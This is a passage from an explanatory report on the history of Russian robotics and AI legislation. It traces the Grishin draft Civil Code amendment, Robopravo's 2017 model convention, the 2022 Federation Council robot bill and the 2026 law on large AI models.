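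In 2017 Arkhipov and Naumov were still revising the text and writing the separate robotics law on which it relied. The best evidence that the draft was not before the Duma is an article about the Duma's plans for robots, which the business news outlet RBC published on 20 November 2017 and Robopravo's digest reprinted. The article mentions the Grishin draft only as an earlier attempt at regulation. Grishin told RBC through a representative that "we" were continuing to discuss legislative initiatives in the field. If the draft had been before the Duma, both Grishin and the reporters would have had good reason to say so.

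Legal scholars were still treating the draft as a proposal in 2018 and 2019. A deputy could have introduced it after that, but participants in the later debate about AI and legal personality would very likely have noticed.

### Why did it have no sponsor?

None of the people involved seems to have explained publicly why the draft never reached the State Duma. It is unclear whether Grishin or Dentons looked for a sponsor, and there is no report of anyone refusing. The drafters said the text was not ready for parliament, so they may not have wanted a sponsor yet.

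Robopravo's representative told RBC that the "Grishin law" had started a wide discussion. Along with other factors, the representative said, this had raised the question of passing laws on robotics in general, not only amending the Civil Code. By this account, the people closest to the draft had moved on to a larger project within a year.

Sergey Zhigarev, who chaired the Duma committee on economic policy, industry, innovation and entrepreneurship, was a member of Robopravo's expert council and, as a deputy, could have introduced the draft himself. A lack of political contacts is therefore a poor explanation, at least by late 2017. But in his foreword to the November 2017 digest, Zhigarev wrote that legislation on robots should be international from the start. An amendment to one country's Civil Code does not fit that approach very well.

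The draft's content may also have put people off, but this is more of a guess. Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice-president of the mobile operator MTS, headed the working group on regulation in the government's Digital Economy programme. In an article that the same digest reprinted, Ibragimov and Taisiya Chirkova argued that compensation should not be limited just because a robot or program, rather than a human, had caused the harm. They also wanted lawmakers to consider banning contracts that allocate liability, because manufacturers and owners of programs and robots usually push all of it onto the user. The Grishin draft's limit on the owner's liability would have been hard to reconcile with this position, but there is no evidence that Ibragimov's group ever considered the draft.

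Civil lawyers might have objected too. Denuo reports that the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, an expert body, criticised an early version of the 2026 AI bill, partly because some provisions contradicted the Civil Code. Adding a new kind of person to the Code would have been a much bigger change.

### Robopravo and the model convention

The Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence of November 2017 is the clearest successor to the Grishin draft. Robopravo's representative told RBC that the amendments written for Grishin had given the "push" for the convention.

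Robopravo was closely tied to Dentons from the start. According to the centre's representative, Neznamov and Naumov, both Dentons lawyers, started it in early 2017 as a non-profit organisation. Its St Petersburg address was in the same building on Nevsky Prospect that Arkhipov and Naumov gave as their work address. Dentons signed a cooperation agreement with Robopravo on 28 September 2017.

The agreement covered the regulation of robotics, AI and new technologies in Russia in broad terms. In its press release, Dentons described Robopravo as a "virtual platform" for experts, which drafted legal texts and studied foreign law. The release also announced that Robopravo and the national association of robotics companies would meet on 2 October to discuss a strategy for state support of the industry.

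The convention has 42 articles. Neznamov told Realnoe Vremya that he and Naumov had collected rules proposed by others, from Asimov to members of the European Parliament, and added some of their own. McNabb says they also used the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference.

Many of the articles deal with safety:

- Robots must continuously record their operating conditions and everything they do, in a "black box".
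- A robot that physically interacts with people, and that no human directly controls, must have a "red button" that switches it off at once.
- People must not face a greater risk to life or health from a process that uses robots than from the same process without them.
- Developers must presume that an AI technology is dangerous until someone proves otherwise.
- Military robots must have built-in limits that match international humanitarian law and that nobody can alter.

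The convention separately requires that people know about and consent to any interaction with AI. Dentons, as quoted by McNabb, conflated this requirement with the presumption of danger and described a presumption that "conscious interaction with AI is dangerous".

The preamble warns that people might wrongly assume every designer follows Asimov's laws, because popular ideas about intelligent robots come mainly from mass culture and often go no further than those laws. Even so, Article 8 largely repeats Asimov's first law for "intelligent robots", with an exception for harm that is unavoidable and justified and that helps prevent something worse.

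Robopravo's representative told RBC that the convention and the Grishin draft hardly overlapped. That is mostly right, because the convention covers safe design and use, while the draft covered property, contracts and compensation. Even their emergency functions differ. The draft's function called in a human to handle a legal dispute, whereas the convention's red button stops the machine.

The convention clearly overlaps with the Grishin draft on one point. Article 29 of the convention lets robots take part in civil dealings as independent persons, and even own other robots, if the applicable law expressly provides for it. The Grishin draft would have been such a law. The convention therefore allowed for the robot-agent, but did not by itself give any robot legal capacity.

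Robopravo sent the convention to the Duma, the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the United Nations, according to Realnoe Vremya. Zhigarev confirmed to RBC through an assistant that his committee planned to consider it in the first half of 2018, together with proposals for robotics legislation. He said the document would go to the Duma after a broad public discussion.

The convention was a model for an international agreement, not a bill, and would bind nobody until states adopted it, although Article 38 allowed developers, owners and others to declare that they followed it voluntarily. Neznamov did not expect the UN to accept the text unchanged, and said its purpose was to bring together most people's views on how to deal with robots. The reports on the convention cited here do not cover the outcome of the committee's review.

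### Volodin's call and the 2020 Concept

The state's work on robots and AI has no documented connection with the Grishin draft. The closest in time was a February 2017 speech by Volodin, the Duma speaker, who suggested that robot laws could be in place by 2022. He said Russia should take the lead in this field and invited students and professors to help write the rules. He also announced a council of deputies and IT experts to support legislation on the digital economy.

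East-West Digital News reported the speech and the draft in the same article but did not claim that one had led to the other. In his reported remarks, Volodin did not address whether robots should have legal capacity.

By the end of 2017 much of this work had moved into the government's Digital Economy programme. The Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed innovation body responsible for the programme's work on regulation, had brought in about 400 experts from business and science. They had found about 250 legal barriers to the spread of digital technology, according to news reports in the Robopravo digest. Ibragimov said a concept for regulating AI and robots might be drafted in 2018.

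The government adopted a document of this kind, its Concept for regulating AI and robotics, in August 2020. The Concept set out policy for the period to 2024 and did not amend the Civil Code, so it could not give a robot legal capacity. It called for more work on who should be liable for the actions of AI systems and robots, and mentioned insurance and compensation funds as possible ways to pay for harm. No source cited here links the Concept to the Grishin draft.

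### The Federation Council's robot bill

Members of the Federation Council later prepared a bill on robots. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarised the bill in January 2022, using a report by the Russian news agency TASS. Finding a sponsor would not have been a problem this time, because the Federation Council and each of its members can introduce bills.

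The bill defined a robot as a product with at least two parts, controlled by a built-in computer program and able both to follow programmed instructions and to solve problems autonomously. It divided robots into civilian and service robots, with military robots in the service category, and set four classes of danger. It included a register of robot models and components, and banned robots that choose their own actions and have been deliberately equipped to use weapons.

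Some of this resembles the Grishin draft, which also had a register of models and a ban on harmful functions. But these are fairly obvious ideas for anyone regulating robots, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. CNA mentions neither the Grishin draft nor legal capacity for robots. It reports that the bill had gone to the Ministry of Economic Development and the Ministry of Digital Development for comment, which happens before a bill is introduced in the Duma. No source cited here shows that the bill got any further.

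### The AI law of 2026

A bill on AI did become law in 2026, but it differs greatly from what the Grishin drafters had in mind. The Ministry of Digital Development wrote the first version, which was open for public discussion that spring. It defined four roles: the developer of an AI model, the operator of an AI system, the owner of an AI service and its user. Soloviova (2026), in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, notes that this version expressly described developers and operators as people or legal entities, and thinks it reasonable to read the other two roles the same way.

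MV Legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill* explains that the bill would also have made all the people and organisations involved liable for harm in proportion to their fault. Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for the results of using AI if they knew, or should have known, that harm was possible, unless they could prove that they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it. The Grishin draft, by contrast, made manufacturers liable even without fault.

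Denuo reports that after the presidential council's criticism, the drafters removed the liability rules and the provisions on copyright in works made by AI. They also narrowed the bill from AI in general to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that can serve as a basis for many other programs.

With the government as its sponsor, the bill then moved quickly. Vedomosti reported its introduction in the Duma on 25 June 2026. The Duma passed it on 8 July and the Federation Council approved it on 17 July, according to the state news outlet Vesti. The president signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July. The law was due to take effect on 1 September 2026, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027.

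The law does not give AI legal capacity. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law defines the models as computer programs with at least one billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) points out that only an individual entrepreneur or a legal entity can be a developer. None of the accounts of the bill and the law cited in this section mentions the Grishin draft.

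The 2026 law covers large models as software, whether or not they are part of a machine, whereas the Grishin draft excluded most software. A delivery robot running on a small navigation program would fall outside the 2026 law, so a pedestrian it injured would have to rely on the ordinary rules of the Civil Code.
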